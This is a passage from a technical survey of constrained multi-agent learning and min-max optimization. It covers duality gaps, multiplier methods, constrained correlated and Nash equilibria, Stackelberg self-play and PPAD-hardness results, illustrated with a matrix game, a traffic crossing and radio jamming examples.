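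A non-convex safe set does not always produce a duality gap. At the crossing, where each car earns 1 for going and the limit is $pq\le 0.1$, the dual value is 1.1, which equals the reward of the safe policy $(1,0.1)$. But the multiplier $\lambda=1$ is not enough to identify that policy, because every pair in which at least one car always goes has the same Lagrangian value, including $(1,1)$, where the cars always collide.

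Larger neural networks do not remove the gap either. Paternain and colleagues extend their theorem to policies represented by a network, if the network can approximate every policy to within $\varepsilon$, measured by summing the absolute differences in action probabilities in each state. The error in the frequencies is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. But in the matrix game every product policy differs from the common coin by at least $2(\sqrt2-1)\approx 0.83$, so $\varepsilon$ cannot be smaller than this, however accurately a network represents each agent's own probabilities.

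### How the price moves during learning

Suppose the agents in the matrix game find the best joint policy for each value of the multiplier $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ both choose action 2, the cost is 1, and $\lambda$ rises by $\eta/2$ each round until it passes 1. Both then switch to action 1, the cost drops to 0, and $\lambda$ falls by $\eta/2$, so they return to action 2 and keep alternating. Their average reward approaches 3.5 and their average cost approaches 0.5, but in every second round they exceed the cost limit by 0.5. A smaller $\eta$ narrows the range over which $\lambda$ oscillates but does not make the violations smaller.

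Independent learners may never find the best joint policy, since they only need to reach an equilibrium of the game in which the multiplier penalizes cost. If both agents choose action 2, neither gains by switching alone until the multiplier reaches 2. With $\eta=0.01$ that takes 400 rounds, each at twice the permitted cost. Both agents then move to action 1, which is an equilibrium for every value of the multiplier. They stay there as the multiplier falls back to zero, satisfying the constraint with a reward of 3.

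There is also a price that fits the best independent policy. At $\lambda=3-\sqrt2\approx 1.59$, an agent whose partner chooses action 2 with probability 0.707 is indifferent between its actions. Together with the limit, this multiplier certifies that neither agent can gain by a permitted change of its own policy, and Jordan and Kamgarpour use approximate multipliers in the same way, agent by agent, to certify constrained Nash equilibria. But learning does not lead there. If both agents are slightly above 0.707, each gains from going higher, and if both are slightly below, each gains from going lower. Adjusting the price at the same time does not help. For equal probabilities $x$, continuous gradient updates with a price that moves at relative speed $k$ are

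$$\dot x=(3-\lambda)x-1,\qquad \dot\lambda=k\,(x^2-\tfrac12),$$

and near this equilibrium small deviations grow for every $k>0$, because the linearised system has trace $3-\lambda=\sqrt2>0$.

So the multiplier method can be unsafe both while it runs and in the policy it returns. Alatur and colleagues mention earlier experiments in cooperative games where it did well, but those results came without guarantees.

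### Equilibrium with a common signal

If the agents can share a source of randomness, the natural aim is a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a joint action from a joint policy $\pi$, tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, extend the idea to games with constraints. They describe disobedience by a modification, a rule that replaces an agent's recommended action with another, possibly at random and possibly depending on the episode so far. A joint policy is a constrained correlated equilibrium if it satisfies the constraints and no agent can raise its reward by a modification that also satisfies them.

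The common coin in the matrix game qualifies. An agent told to choose action 1 knows that its partner will too, so switching would lower the reward from 3 to 2. For an agent told to choose action 2, switching would lower it from 4 to 2.

In an ordinary game it is enough to check deterministic modifications, but Chen and colleagues prove that randomised ones also matter under constraints. In the crossing example, suppose the light always gives car 1 green and car 2 red. If car 2 always went instead, the cars would always collide, so the limit rules out that deterministic change. But car 2 could ignore the red light one time in ten and reach exactly the permitted collision probability of 0.1. Always giving car 1 the right of way therefore passes the deterministic test but is not an equilibrium.

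A fair light that never shows two greens fails as well, because each car can run some of its red lights within the limit. In equilibrium, the light's own signals must already reach the limit. It could show green to car 1 alone 45% of the time, to car 2 alone 45% of the time, and to both 10% of the time, so that each car goes 55% of the time. A car that runs a red light always meets the other car, so to stay within the limit it would have to skip more green lights than the number of red lights it runs. When the cars randomise independently, the symmetric equilibrium lets each go only 31.6% of the time. The best total at the crossing is 1.1 with or without correlation, but correlation lets the cars share it equally.

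*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) uses an earlier definition that leaves the limit out of the equilibrium condition. It looks for correlated equilibria of the game penalized by Lagrange multipliers. Chen and colleagues object that these need not be equilibria of the constrained game. In the matrix game with a multiplier of 1, for example, if both agents always choose action 2, they are at an equilibrium of the penalized game but break the limit.

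Chen and colleagues also prove strong duality for one agent's choice of modification while the joint policy stays fixed. They describe each modified policy by the probabilities it gives to whole episodes, then show that the Lagrangian is linear in these probabilities and that one agent's modifications produce a convex and compact set of them. The agent can mix two of its own modifications without anyone else's cooperation. This result doesn't contradict the matrix game, where the gap appears only when both agents' policies vary at once.

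They need a version of Slater's condition in which, whatever the joint policy is, every agent can bring the cost below its limit by a fixed margin by changing only its own policy. In the matrix game, an agent can always choose action 1, which leaves a margin of 1/2. With two cars at the crossing, either can wait. The condition fails with three cars if the limit covers any collision, because when two of them always go, the third cannot prevent them from colliding.

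### The algorithm and its random draw

In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, each agent keeps its own multipliers, which start at zero. In every round, a subroutine computes an approximate correlated equilibrium of the game with the current multiplier terms added to the rewards. The agents then update their multipliers as in the single-agent method, keeping them within a fixed range that contains the optimal multipliers. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns one of the $T$ joint policies at random.

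The subroutine can aim for a correlated equilibrium because that is a tractable problem, whereas computing a Nash equilibrium of a general Markov game has no known polynomial-time method. If it solves each priced game to accuracy $\varepsilon$, Chen and colleagues bound both the gain from disobeying and the violation of the limit by terms of order $1/\sqrt T+\varepsilon$. With V-learning, a decentralised algorithm for unconstrained Markov games, as the subroutine, the method needs on the order of

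$$H^9SA^2/\varepsilon^4$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the episode length, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the largest number of actions any agent has. V-learning alone needs about $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ without constraints. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the samples by 16 instead of 4.

Chen and colleagues state their bound on violations for the policy that the algorithm draws, and they count only excess cost, so a policy under the limit cannot offset one above it. This bound cannot hold in general in the matrix game. If the subroutine returns the better of the two pure equilibria at each value of the multiplier, the agents alternate as before, and in a long run about half of the policies cost 1. The expected excess of the drawn policy stays near 1/4, however large $T$ is, although the average cost of all the policies approaches the limit. The guarantee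 therefore makes sense if the agents draw a new policy before each episode, but not if they draw one policy and keep it.

The agents must also share the random draw that selects a policy. At the crossing, both cars go when the multiplier is below 1, and the subroutine can give either car the right of way when it is above 1. The multiplier then settles around 1, and one policy in ten sends both cars. Suppose half of the remaining policies send only the first car and half send only the second. If the cars share a draw, they collide in 10% of approaches, which the constraint permits. If each car draws its own policy, each goes 55% of the time independently of the other, and they collide in about 30% of approaches. A traffic light or a random number generator with a common seed solves this problem, but fully independent learning excludes that form of coordination.

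### Policies that change over time

Agents can alternate between joint policies instead of drawing one at random. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* (2025), a workshop paper, studies games where each agent has its own constraints, but the constrained costs also depend on the other agents' actions and the shared state. Each agent has local multipliers that set the penalties for its constraints. The agents solve the game with these penalties, simulate episodes to estimate their rewards and violations, update their multipliers from their own observations, and repeat. The sequence of joint policies converges to a feasible but non-stationary Nash equilibrium. The solution is the sequence itself, so the agents must keep changing policies after training.

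In the matrix game, the agents can alternate between both choosing action 1 and both choosing action 2, which earns 3.5 per round on average and meets the limit on average without any randomizing. If both see the same costs and start from the same multiplier, they compute the same multiplier in each round and can switch actions together, so the multiplier serves as a common signal. They must still agree on which equilibrium to play whenever the game penalized by the multiplier has several, as it does here. The limit also holds only over a long run, so at the crossing there would be rounds in which the cars are certain to crash.

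### A disputed claim of strong duality

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, argue that multipliers can work for potential games after all. They claim that strong duality holds if, whatever the other agents do, each agent has a policy that keeps the shared cost below the limit by some margin $u>0$. They propose testing this condition by treating all the other agents as one opponent that tries to maximise the cost, and solving the resulting zero-sum game for each agent.

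The matrix game meets the condition with $u=1/2$, because either agent can bring the cost to zero by always choosing action 1. It also has a shared constraint and a common reward, and therefore a potential. Feng and colleagues, like Alatur and colleagues, require an equilibrium to be a product policy. By Feng and colleagues' theorem the gap should be zero, but calculating it for this game gives 0.414, so the theorem is false for product policies.

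Feng and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues' proof and represent each joint policy by the probabilities it gives to whole episodes. Their error is to state that the set of these probabilities is convex. It is convex if the agents may correlate, and it was convex for the modifications of a single agent, but it is not convex for all product policies together. In the matrix game, the point halfway between "both choose action 1" and "both choose action 2" is the common coin, which no pair of independent policies can reproduce. Slater's condition does not help, since it only ensures that safe policies exist with some room to spare.

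This does not by itself invalidate their algorithm. It alternates between computing an approximate Nash equilibrium of the penalised potential game and adjusting the multiplier, then returns one of the resulting policies at random, with weights that may favour later rounds. The convergence proof uses strong duality only for one agent's best response to partners whose policies are fixed. This is a single-agent constrained problem, so Paternain and colleagues' theorem applies.

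But their bound on constraint violation fails for another reason. The proof compares the prices in the run with a reference price $\tilde\lambda$, using an inequality that holds when $\tilde\lambda$ is the same in every round, because terms from neighbouring rounds then cancel. Feng and colleagues instead choose $\tilde\lambda$ separately for each round, according to whether that round's policy respects the limit. With a constant $\tilde\lambda$, the argument bounds the average cost but not the average excess. In the alternating run of the matrix game, every policy is an exact Nash equilibrium of its priced game and the average cost approaches 1/2, but a uniformly drawn policy has an expected excess near 1/4. According to their theorem, that excess should shrink to zero.

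Feng and colleagues do not need a safe starting policy, and they report a sample complexity of order $1/\varepsilon^5$, the same as for Jordan and colleagues' independent algorithm. For the algorithm as a whole, these advantages hold only under a weaker reading of the result, in which the agents draw a policy together before each episode. The average cost then approaches the limit, but the mixture is a correlated policy, not the product equilibrium that Feng and colleagues sought.

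### Convex games, where a common price works

Multipliers have a much better record in games where agents choose quantities and the constraint is jointly convex. Take two agents that each choose a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1, pay $(x_i-1)^2$, and must keep $x_1+x_2\le 1$. Both would like to choose 1. At price $\lambda$, each minimises $(x_i-1)^2+\lambda x_i$ and chooses

$$x_i=1-\lambda/2 .$$

The agents' choices sum to $2-\lambda$, so at $\lambda=1$ they choose $(0.5,0.5)$ and meet the limit exactly. The duality gap is zero because the dual value and the lowest total payment within the limit are both 0.5. In the matrix game, the cost jumped from 1 to 0 when $\lambda$ passed 1. Here the agents' choices change smoothly with $\lambda$, and each value of $\lambda$ has only one best response.

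Requiring both agents to have the same multiplier also selects an equilibrium. Every point on the line $x_1+x_2=1$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium of this game. An agent's multiplier is its marginal gain from a looser constraint. At $(x,1-x)$ this is $2(1-x)$ for agent 1 and $2x$ for agent 2, so the multipliers are equal only at the even split. Game theorists call an equilibrium with equal multipliers for all agents a variational equilibrium.

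*Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2018) shows that agents can learn such an equilibrium without exchanging messages or knowing their payoff functions or any gradients. The method treats the multiplier as the action of an extra, fictitious player, which raises it when the agents exceed the limit. Each real agent draws its action from a normal distribution and shifts the mean according to its own observed payoff, the measured value of the constraint and the current multiplier. A central coordinator can act as the fictitious player, or the agents can update the multiplier themselves if each can measure the violation.

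This process converges to a variational equilibrium with probability 1. The main assumptions are that each agent's payment is convex in its own action, that the shared constraint is convex in all actions together, that some joint action lies strictly inside the limit, and that the game has a strictly convex potential. The proof also relies on a monotonicity condition on the game with the extra player. In the matrix game, each agent's payment is convex in its own action because its expected reward is linear in its own probability. But the cost $pq$ is not jointly convex, and the potential has the wrong curvature along the line where both agents raise their probabilities together.

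*Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) extends the approach to robots that move over time, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and limits on the probability of unsafe outcomes. Under suitable conditions, adding the constraints to the costs, weighted by any given set of multipliers, produces a game with a unique Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, every robot's control is a linear function of the state plus a constant. The gradients of the dual functions then change at a bounded rate, which is enough to prove that the multiplier updates converge.

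Even in convex games, the guarantee covers only the end of learning. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour note that their agents satisfy the constraint upon convergence. In the two-agent example, if the multiplier starts at zero and changes by $\eta=0.1$ times the violation each round, the agents begin with a sum of 2, twice the limit. The excess then shrinks by a tenth each round, so it takes 44 rounds to fall below 1% of the limit, and the agents exceed the limit throughout.

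## Self-play between opponents who share a limit

The theory behind self-play is strongest for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. There, a policy trained only against copies of itself can have guaranteed performance against any opponent. This guarantee depends on the minimax theorem, which can fail when the two players share a limit.

### When any policy may meet any other

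Let $f(x,y)$ be the amount that player 1 pays to player 2. Player 1 chooses $x$ from a fixed set $X$ to keep the payment low, and player 2 chooses $y$ from a fixed set $Y$ to make it high. If player 1 has to announce its choice first, it can hold the payment to $\min_x\max_y f$. If player 2 announces first, it can secure $\max_y\min_x f$. Announcing first is never an advantage:

$$\max_{y}\min_{x} f(x,y)\;\le\;\min_{x}\max_{y} f(x,y).$$

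The proof takes one line. For any $x'$ and $y'$,

$$\min_x f(x,y')\;\le\; f(x',y')\;\le\;\max_y f(x',y).$$

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, says when the two sides are equal. As Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, state it, $f$ must be convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, and both sets must be convex and compact. Finite games with randomised choices qualify, because the expected payment is linear in each player's probabilities. The common number is the value $v$ of the game, and some pair $(x^*,y^*)$ satisfies

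$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\; v\;\le\; f(x,y^*)\qquad\text{for all } x\in X,\ y\in Y.$$

Player 1 therefore never loses more than $v$ on average against any opponent if it uses $x^*$. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that chooses each move with probability one third breaks even on average against everybody. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) notes that linear programming finds such an equilibrium in polynomial time.

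Self-play can find it too. Suppose two learners play many rounds, and each does on average at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best fixed choice it could have made in hindsight. If $f$ is linear in each player's policy, adding these two conditions gives

$$\max_y f(\bar x,y)-\min_x f(x,\bar y)\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

for the average policies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. The left side, the exploitability of the pair, is never negative and is zero exactly at an equilibrium. A trainer can therefore measure progress without bringing in any outside opponent. The trainer can also take $x^*$ from one training run and $y^*$ from another, since in an ordinary zero-sum game these again form an equilibrium with the same value.

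All of this assumes that every $x$ may be paired with every $y$. The one-line proof needs this assumption for its middle term, $f(x',y')$, because $(x',y')$ must be a permitted pair.

### A limit that reverses the inequality

Let both players choose a number between 0 and 1, with

$$f(x,y)=x+2y\qquad\text{and}\qquad x+y\le 1.$$

If player 1 moves first, player 2 responds with the largest permitted $y$, which is $1-x$. The payment is then $x+2(1-x)=2-x$, so player 1 does best with $x=1$ and pays 1. If player 2 moves first, player 1 responds with $x=0$. The payment is $2y$, and player 2 secures 2 with $y=1$. Hence

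$$\max_y\min_x f=2\;>\;1=\min_x\max_y f,$$

where the inner choice has to respect the limit.

| Order of play | $(x,y)$ | Payment | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 moves first | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| Player 2 moves first | (0, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| Both use their first-mover policies | (1, 1) | 3 | No, the sum is 2 |
| Simultaneous equilibrium | (0, 1) | 2 | Yes |

Without the limit, the payment would be 2 in either order. The limit helps player 1 only if it moves first, because it can then use up the shared allowance. Taking $x=1$ adds one to player 1's payment but stops player 2 from adding two. This outcome is not an equilibrium in simultaneous play, because player 1 always gains by lowering $x$ when $y$ is fixed.

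Each first-mover guarantee depends on the opponent obeying the constraint. If player 2 ignores it and answers $x=1$ with $y=1$, player 1 pays 3 instead of 1. Player 2 still receives at least 2 against a disobedient opponent, because a higher $x$ only adds to the payment, but the opponent can still break the limit. To respect the limit against every opponent in $[0,1]$, player 1 has to choose $x=0$ and may pay 2, while player 2 has to choose $y=0$ and is guaranteed only 0. The usual inequality then holds again, as $0\le 2$, but the gap between the two amounts means that the game has no value in this sense.

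The measure of exploitability also becomes unreliable. With permitted responses only, the most player 1 can pay after choosing $x$ is $2-x$, and the least player 2 can receive after choosing $y$ is $2y$. The difference is

$$2-x-2y,$$

which is 0 at the equilibrium $(0,1)$ but $-1$ at the forbidden pair $(1,1)$. A trainer that picks the policy with the best worst case for each player separately will end up at $(1,1)$. Among pairs within the limit, the measure is never negative and is zero only at the equilibrium, so it still works if the trainer keeps each pair together and checks the limit.

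Learning itself does not fail in this example. Player 1 keeps lowering $x$, which frees allowance that player 2 uses to raise $y$. Even when both players take projected steps simultaneously, they stay within the limit and reach $(0,1)$.

### A transmitter and a jammer

Both players may also want more of the shared allowance. *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang, 2021) describes a user who transmits over several radio channels and a jammer who adds noise to lower the user's transmission rate. A cap on their combined power in each channel protects other users of the band.

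Take a single channel, and let the user's power $u$ and the jammer's power $j$ lie between 0 and 1. With background noise and signal gains of 1, their formula for the rate becomes

$$R(u,j)=\log\Big(1+\frac{u}{1+j}\Big),\qquad u+j\le 1.$$

Without the cap, both use full power and the rate is $\log 1.5\approx 0.41$. With the cap, whoever moves first takes the whole allowance. The user gets $\log 2\approx 0.69$ by moving first, but has to stay silent if the jammer moves first.

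If the user and jammer choose simultaneously, every pair with $u+j=1$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium, and the rates at these equilibria range from 0 to 0.69. All equilibria of an ordinary zero-sum game have the same value, but here the outcome depends on which equilibrium self-play reaches. As at the crossing, policies from different equilibria may also exceed the shared limit when combined. For example, the user's policy from $(1,0)$ and the jammer's from $(0,1)$ together put twice the permitted power into the channel. Partners who want the same outcome can fail in the same way.

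As in the matrix game, simultaneous updates can break the limit here. If both players start at 0.4, each may go up to 0.6, for a total of 1.2. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "unsafe" gradient descent-ascent, which projects each player's gradient step separately, from the "safe" version, which projects the pair jointly. Finding a resting point is equally hard for both versions, but the difference matters during learning.

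A jammer has little reason to respect a cap that protects other people's transmissions, so the rates above are doubtful as predictions of an attack. The other application from Tsaknakis and co-authors is more convincing because its limit is physical. An attacker sends traffic through a network to force the regular user onto more expensive routes, and the traffic on each link cannot exceed its capacity, whatever either side chooses.

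### Treating one player as the leader

Goktas and Greenwald conclude that, without a minimax theorem, these problems are better understood as sequential games. A leader chooses $x$, then a follower observes $x$ and chooses the best $y$ the constraint still permits. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses the best $x$ given how the follower will respond. Like Ichiishi, they find it arguably unreasonable to assume that players who move simultaneously will obey such constraints.

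Their example has $f(x,y)=x^2+y+1$, with both choices between −1 and 1 and $x+y\le 0$. If the minimiser leads, the follower picks $y=-x$, and the leader's payment is the value function

$$V(x)=x^2-x+1.$$

It is lowest at $x=1/2$, where the payment is 3/4. If the maximiser leads, it chooses $y=1$ and forces $x=-1$, for a payment of 3.

The example also shows why ordinary gradient play can miss the leader's solution. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x$ is $2x$, but the gradient of $V$ is $2x-1$ because a higher $x$ tightens the follower's limit. With a step size of 1, a leader that follows the gradient of $f$ alternates between $x$ and $-x$, which average to 0. A leader that follows the gradient of $V$ from $x=1/8$ alternates between 1/8 and 7/8, which average to the correct 1/2. With shorter steps, the leader that follows the gradient of $f$ stops oscillating but still reaches the wrong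 point, $x=0$, where the payment is 1.

If $V$ is convex, $f$ is concave in $y$, and some regularity conditions hold, Goktas and Greenwald's algorithms find an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in polynomial time. Their algorithm for computing both players' choices needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ iterations in the general convex-concave case and about $1/\varepsilon$ in the strongly convex-strongly concave case. *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) notes that the model reduces to an ordinary min-max game when every pair of choices satisfies the coupling constraint.

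Later work extends the leader-follower model to Markov games. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022), by Goktas and co-authors, uses value iteration to solve games whose rewards and transitions are known. *Convex-Concave Zero-sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (2024) uses policy gradients and learns only from observed play. In self-play, the leader-follower model requires a fixed leader, both during training and afterwards. Two copies that had both trained as leaders would produce the pair $(1,1)$ in the $x+2y$ game.

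### How a simple objective becomes hard

The assumption that $V$ is convex is stronger than it looks. Tsaknakis and co-authors give a one-dimensional example with

$$f(x,y)=x^2-\tfrac12xy-4y^2,\qquad x\in[0,1],\quad y\in[-1,1],\quad x=2y.$$

The objective is strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$, meaning that it curves at least as much as a fixed parabola in each direction. This is the best case for an ordinary min-max problem. But the follower has to choose $y=x/2$, and substituting this gives

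$$V(x)=x^2-\tfrac14x^2-x^2=-\tfrac14x^2,$$

which is concave. The minimum lies at the end of the interval, and the gradient vanishes at $x=0$, the leader's worst choice.

With one variable, the leader can simply compare the two ends. With $n$ variables, the same substitution can turn a strongly convex-concave game into

$$\min_{x\in[0,1]^n}\ \tfrac14x^\top Qx+d^\top x$$

for a matrix $Q$ that makes this function concave. Its minimum lies at one of $2^n$ corners, and finding it is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Without coupling, the gradients at any pair of choices define a plane that has every solution on one side. An algorithm can therefore keep cutting away part of the search region and finish in polynomial time.

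In the games so far, the second mover has to stay within whatever limit the first mover has left. Tsaknakis and co-authors prove that the min-max value may then be below, equal to or above the max-min value. They also consider games in which the first mover has to leave enough room for the second mover's unrestricted best response. In those games the min-max value is at least the max-min value, as usual. In the $x+2y$ game, player 2 always wants $y=1$, so if player 1 leads, it has to choose $x=0$. The value is then 2, the same as when player 2 leads.

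Tsaknakis and co-authors prove that moving the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier leaves no duality gap if $f$ is strongly concave in $y$ and the follower always has a suitable permitted choice. The minimiser then chooses both $x$ and the multiplier. Their NP-hard games satisfy these conditions, so the new problem has the same value as the original but is just as hard to solve.

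### From product sets to separate limits

Finding the leader's best choice is NP-hard here, but an equilibrium of simultaneous play can be much easier to find. For example, under the constraint $x=2y$, each player has only one permitted choice once the other's is fixed, so every permitted pair, including $(0,0)$, is a constrained Nash equilibrium.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, study only local simultaneous equilibria, where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by a small permitted change. They compare product constraints, jointly convex shared constraints, and separate limits for each player. They call the separate limits "independent", although these still couple the players.

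They measure difficulty with the complexity class PPAD. Its standard problem involves a directed graph with $2^N$ nodes, each with at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. Short programs compute the neighbours of any node. Given a node where one line of edges starts, the task is to find another node where a line starts or ends. One must exist because the line cannot continue forever, but following it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem, including finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game.

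The hardness proof starts from a variational inequality. Given a function $F$ that assigns a vector to each point of the cube $[0,1]^d$, the task is to find a point $z$ with

$$F(z)^\top(z'-z)\ge 0\qquad\text{for every } z'\in[0,1]^d.$$

Such a $z$ is a resting point because a player trying to move in the direction $-F(z)$ cannot make progress there without leaving the cube. Finding an approximate resting point is PPAD-hard even when $F(z)=Dz+c$ for a matrix $D$ and a vector $c$.

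Separate constraints turn this problem into a game with a very simple objective. Player 1 may choose any $x$ in the cube, but player 2 must choose $y=x$. The payment is

$$f(x,y)=x^\top F(y),$$

which is linear in each player's choice. At an equilibrium, $x$ minimises the payment while $y$ stays fixed, and since $y=x$, this makes $x$ a solution of the variational inequality. With $d=1$ and $F(z)=z-\tfrac12$, for example, player 1 pays $x(y-\tfrac12)$. If both choose 0.8, player 1 wants to move to 0, and if both choose 0.2, it wants to move to 1. Only at 0.5 does it have no reason to move. In one dimension this point is easy to find, but in many dimensions it can be as hard to find as the end of the line.

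Rewards alone could not easily make player 2 imitate player 1. In a zero-sum game, rewarding player 2 for staying close to player 1 also penalizes player 1, who would then try to get away. The constraint forces player 2 to imitate player 1 without rewarding or penalizing either player for it.

A shared limit cannot tie player 2 to player 1 while leaving player 1 free. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore require each coordinate of $x$ and $y$ to differ by at most a small $\Delta$, and change the payment to

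$$f(x,y)=(x-y)^\top F(x).$$

Player 2 tries to move in the direction $-F(x)$, and Player 1 tries to move in almost the same direction because $x$ and $y$ are close. At the edge of the permitted region, the limit may stop one player, but the other can still move in that direction. The pair therefore stops moving only near a solution of the variational inequality.

This objective is quadratic in $x$ and linear in $y$. With product constraints, algorithms find local solutions for such nonconvex-concave objectives in time polynomial in the dimension and $1/\varepsilon$. The shared limit alone makes the difference. The table gives the worst-case difficulty of finding an approximate equilibrium, which only has to be local if the objective is not convex-concave:

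| Objective | Product constraints | Jointly convex shared limit | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex in $x$, concave in $y$ | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard |
| Only concave in $y$ | Polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Neither | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

Separate limits also make existence less certain, since an equilibrium is guaranteed in general only if small violations are tolerated. The collision limit $pq\le 0.1$ at the crossing is shared but not jointly convex, so the positive result for shared limits does not cover it. The crossing may still be easy to solve, because the hardness results only rule out an algorithm that is fast on every game of a given type, and many individual games are easy.

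### Hard games without any coupling

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that games where the payment is neither convex in $x$ nor concave in $y$ are also PPAD-hard under product constraints, which had been an open question. The proof encodes a logical circuit in the distances between the two players' choices. If the players stay apart where the circuit requires it, their equilibrium solves the circuit. If they come together there instead, their common choice solves a hidden variational inequality of the kind described above. Both problems are PPAD-hard, so finding an equilibrium means solving a hard problem even though no constraint links the players.

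This result assumes that PPAD problems are hard. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove hardness without this assumption for algorithms that can only query the payment and its gradient at chosen points, as gradient-based self-play does. In the worst case, these algorithms need exponentially many queries in the dimension, even if the required accuracy becomes only polynomially finer as the dimension grows.

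*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows PPAD-hardness even for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms. In separate work, Anagnostides and co-authors also prove hardness for quadratic objectives and apply it to team games, where teammates share a reward but randomise independently. A Nash equilibrium is easy to find with one player on each team, but with two on each team the problem is PPAD-complete, as hard as in games with arbitrary rewards. A team's expected reward is linear in each member's probabilities but not convex or concave in all of them together. The same property caused the duality gap in the matrix game, where two partners could not correlate their choices.

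Low dimensions make the problem only somewhat easier. For one variable per player, Kalavasis and colleagues show that a deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ queries. A hundredfold improvement in accuracy therefore requires at least ten times as many queries, which is manageable, but getting $k$ correct digits requires a number of queries exponential in $k$. They also prove that the problem is CLS-hard. CLS is a smaller class than PPAD and contains the problem of finding resting points of ordinary gradient descent.

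### Opponents that can still learn

The convex-concave case remains tractable under a jointly convex shared limit because both players' conditions fit into one variational inequality. Let $K$ be the set of permitted pairs, and let

$$G(x,y)=\big(\nabla_xf(x,y),\,-\nabla_yf(x,y)\big).$$

A pair $z\in K$ with $G(z)^\top(z'-z)\ge0$ for all $z'\in K$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium, since a permitted change by one player is just a particular choice of $z'$. If $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, then $G$ is monotone:

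$$\big(G(z)-G(z')\big)^\top(z-z')\ge 0,$$

and standard algorithms solve monotone variational inequalities efficiently. In the $x+2y$ game, $G=(1,-2)$ everywhere, so the problem reduces to minimising $x-2y$ over the triangle of permitted pairs, which gives $(0,1)$.

In Goktas and Greenwald's example, every pair $(x,-x)$ with $x\le 0$ is an equilibrium, and the minimiser's loss ranges from 1 to 3 across these equilibria. Solving the variational inequality gives $(-1/2,1/2)$, where the loss is 1.75, but the minimiser would lose only 0.75 by moving first. So although the variational inequality is tractable, its solution lacks the guarantee that an ordinary minimax policy offers.

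These algorithms require projecting the pair jointly onto $K$, which a self-play trainer can do but an independent learner cannot. When a policy is used without its training partner, its bound on the payment holds only against opponents whose choices fit within the limit.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply this structure to a class of Markov games with unknown transitions. Each player moves through its own states, and neither affects the other's transitions. The reward may depend on both players' states and actions, but the costs have to add up:

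$$V^{g}(\pi_1)+V^{h}(\pi_2)\le b.$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are the players' own cost functions and $b$ is their common budget. In terms of state-action frequencies, the expected reward is linear in each player's policy and the constraint is jointly linear in both, so the game is in the tractable convex-concave case. A collision limit does not have this linear form, because the probability of a collision is a product rather than a sum.

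In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It uses past episodes to estimate the transitions and forms a set of models that are plausible given the data.
2. It updates both players' frequencies, allowing any that are consistent with a plausible model. A single multiplier penalises each player for its own cost.
3. It updates the multiplier from the estimated total cost, as in the single-agent method.

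The opponents therefore compete for reward but cooperate on the limit. Ding and co-authors explicitly treat the players this way, because either one could have caused a violation and the algorithm needs a rule for whom to penalise.

If some joint policy stays strictly within the budget, then with high probability both the regret and the accumulated violation after $T$ episodes are at most of order

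$$(|X|+|Y|)\,L\sqrt{T(|A|+|B|)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of the players' states, $|A|$ and $|B|$ the numbers of their actions, and $L$ is the episode length. The average violation per episode thus falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so a hundred times as many episodes reduce its bound to a tenth. The rewards may even change arbitrarily from episode to episode, but the costs have to come from a fixed distribution.

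Both measures are weaker than they may appear. The violation is the positive part of the total excess, so cheap episodes offset expensive ones. Regret compares each player's policies with those of a fixed equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$ by adding up

$$f(x_t,y^*)-f(x^*,y_t).$$

Suppose the payment is $(1+y-x)/2$ and the limit is $x+y\le1$. The regret in episode $t$, measured against any equilibrium, is then $(1-x_t-y_t)/2$. If the players alternate between $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, their total regret and total violation are both zero after every two episodes, although every other episode uses twice the budget. The average policies $(0.5,0.5)$ respect the limit because the shared cost is the sum of the two players' costs. Averaging did not help in the earlier matrix game, which had a product limit.

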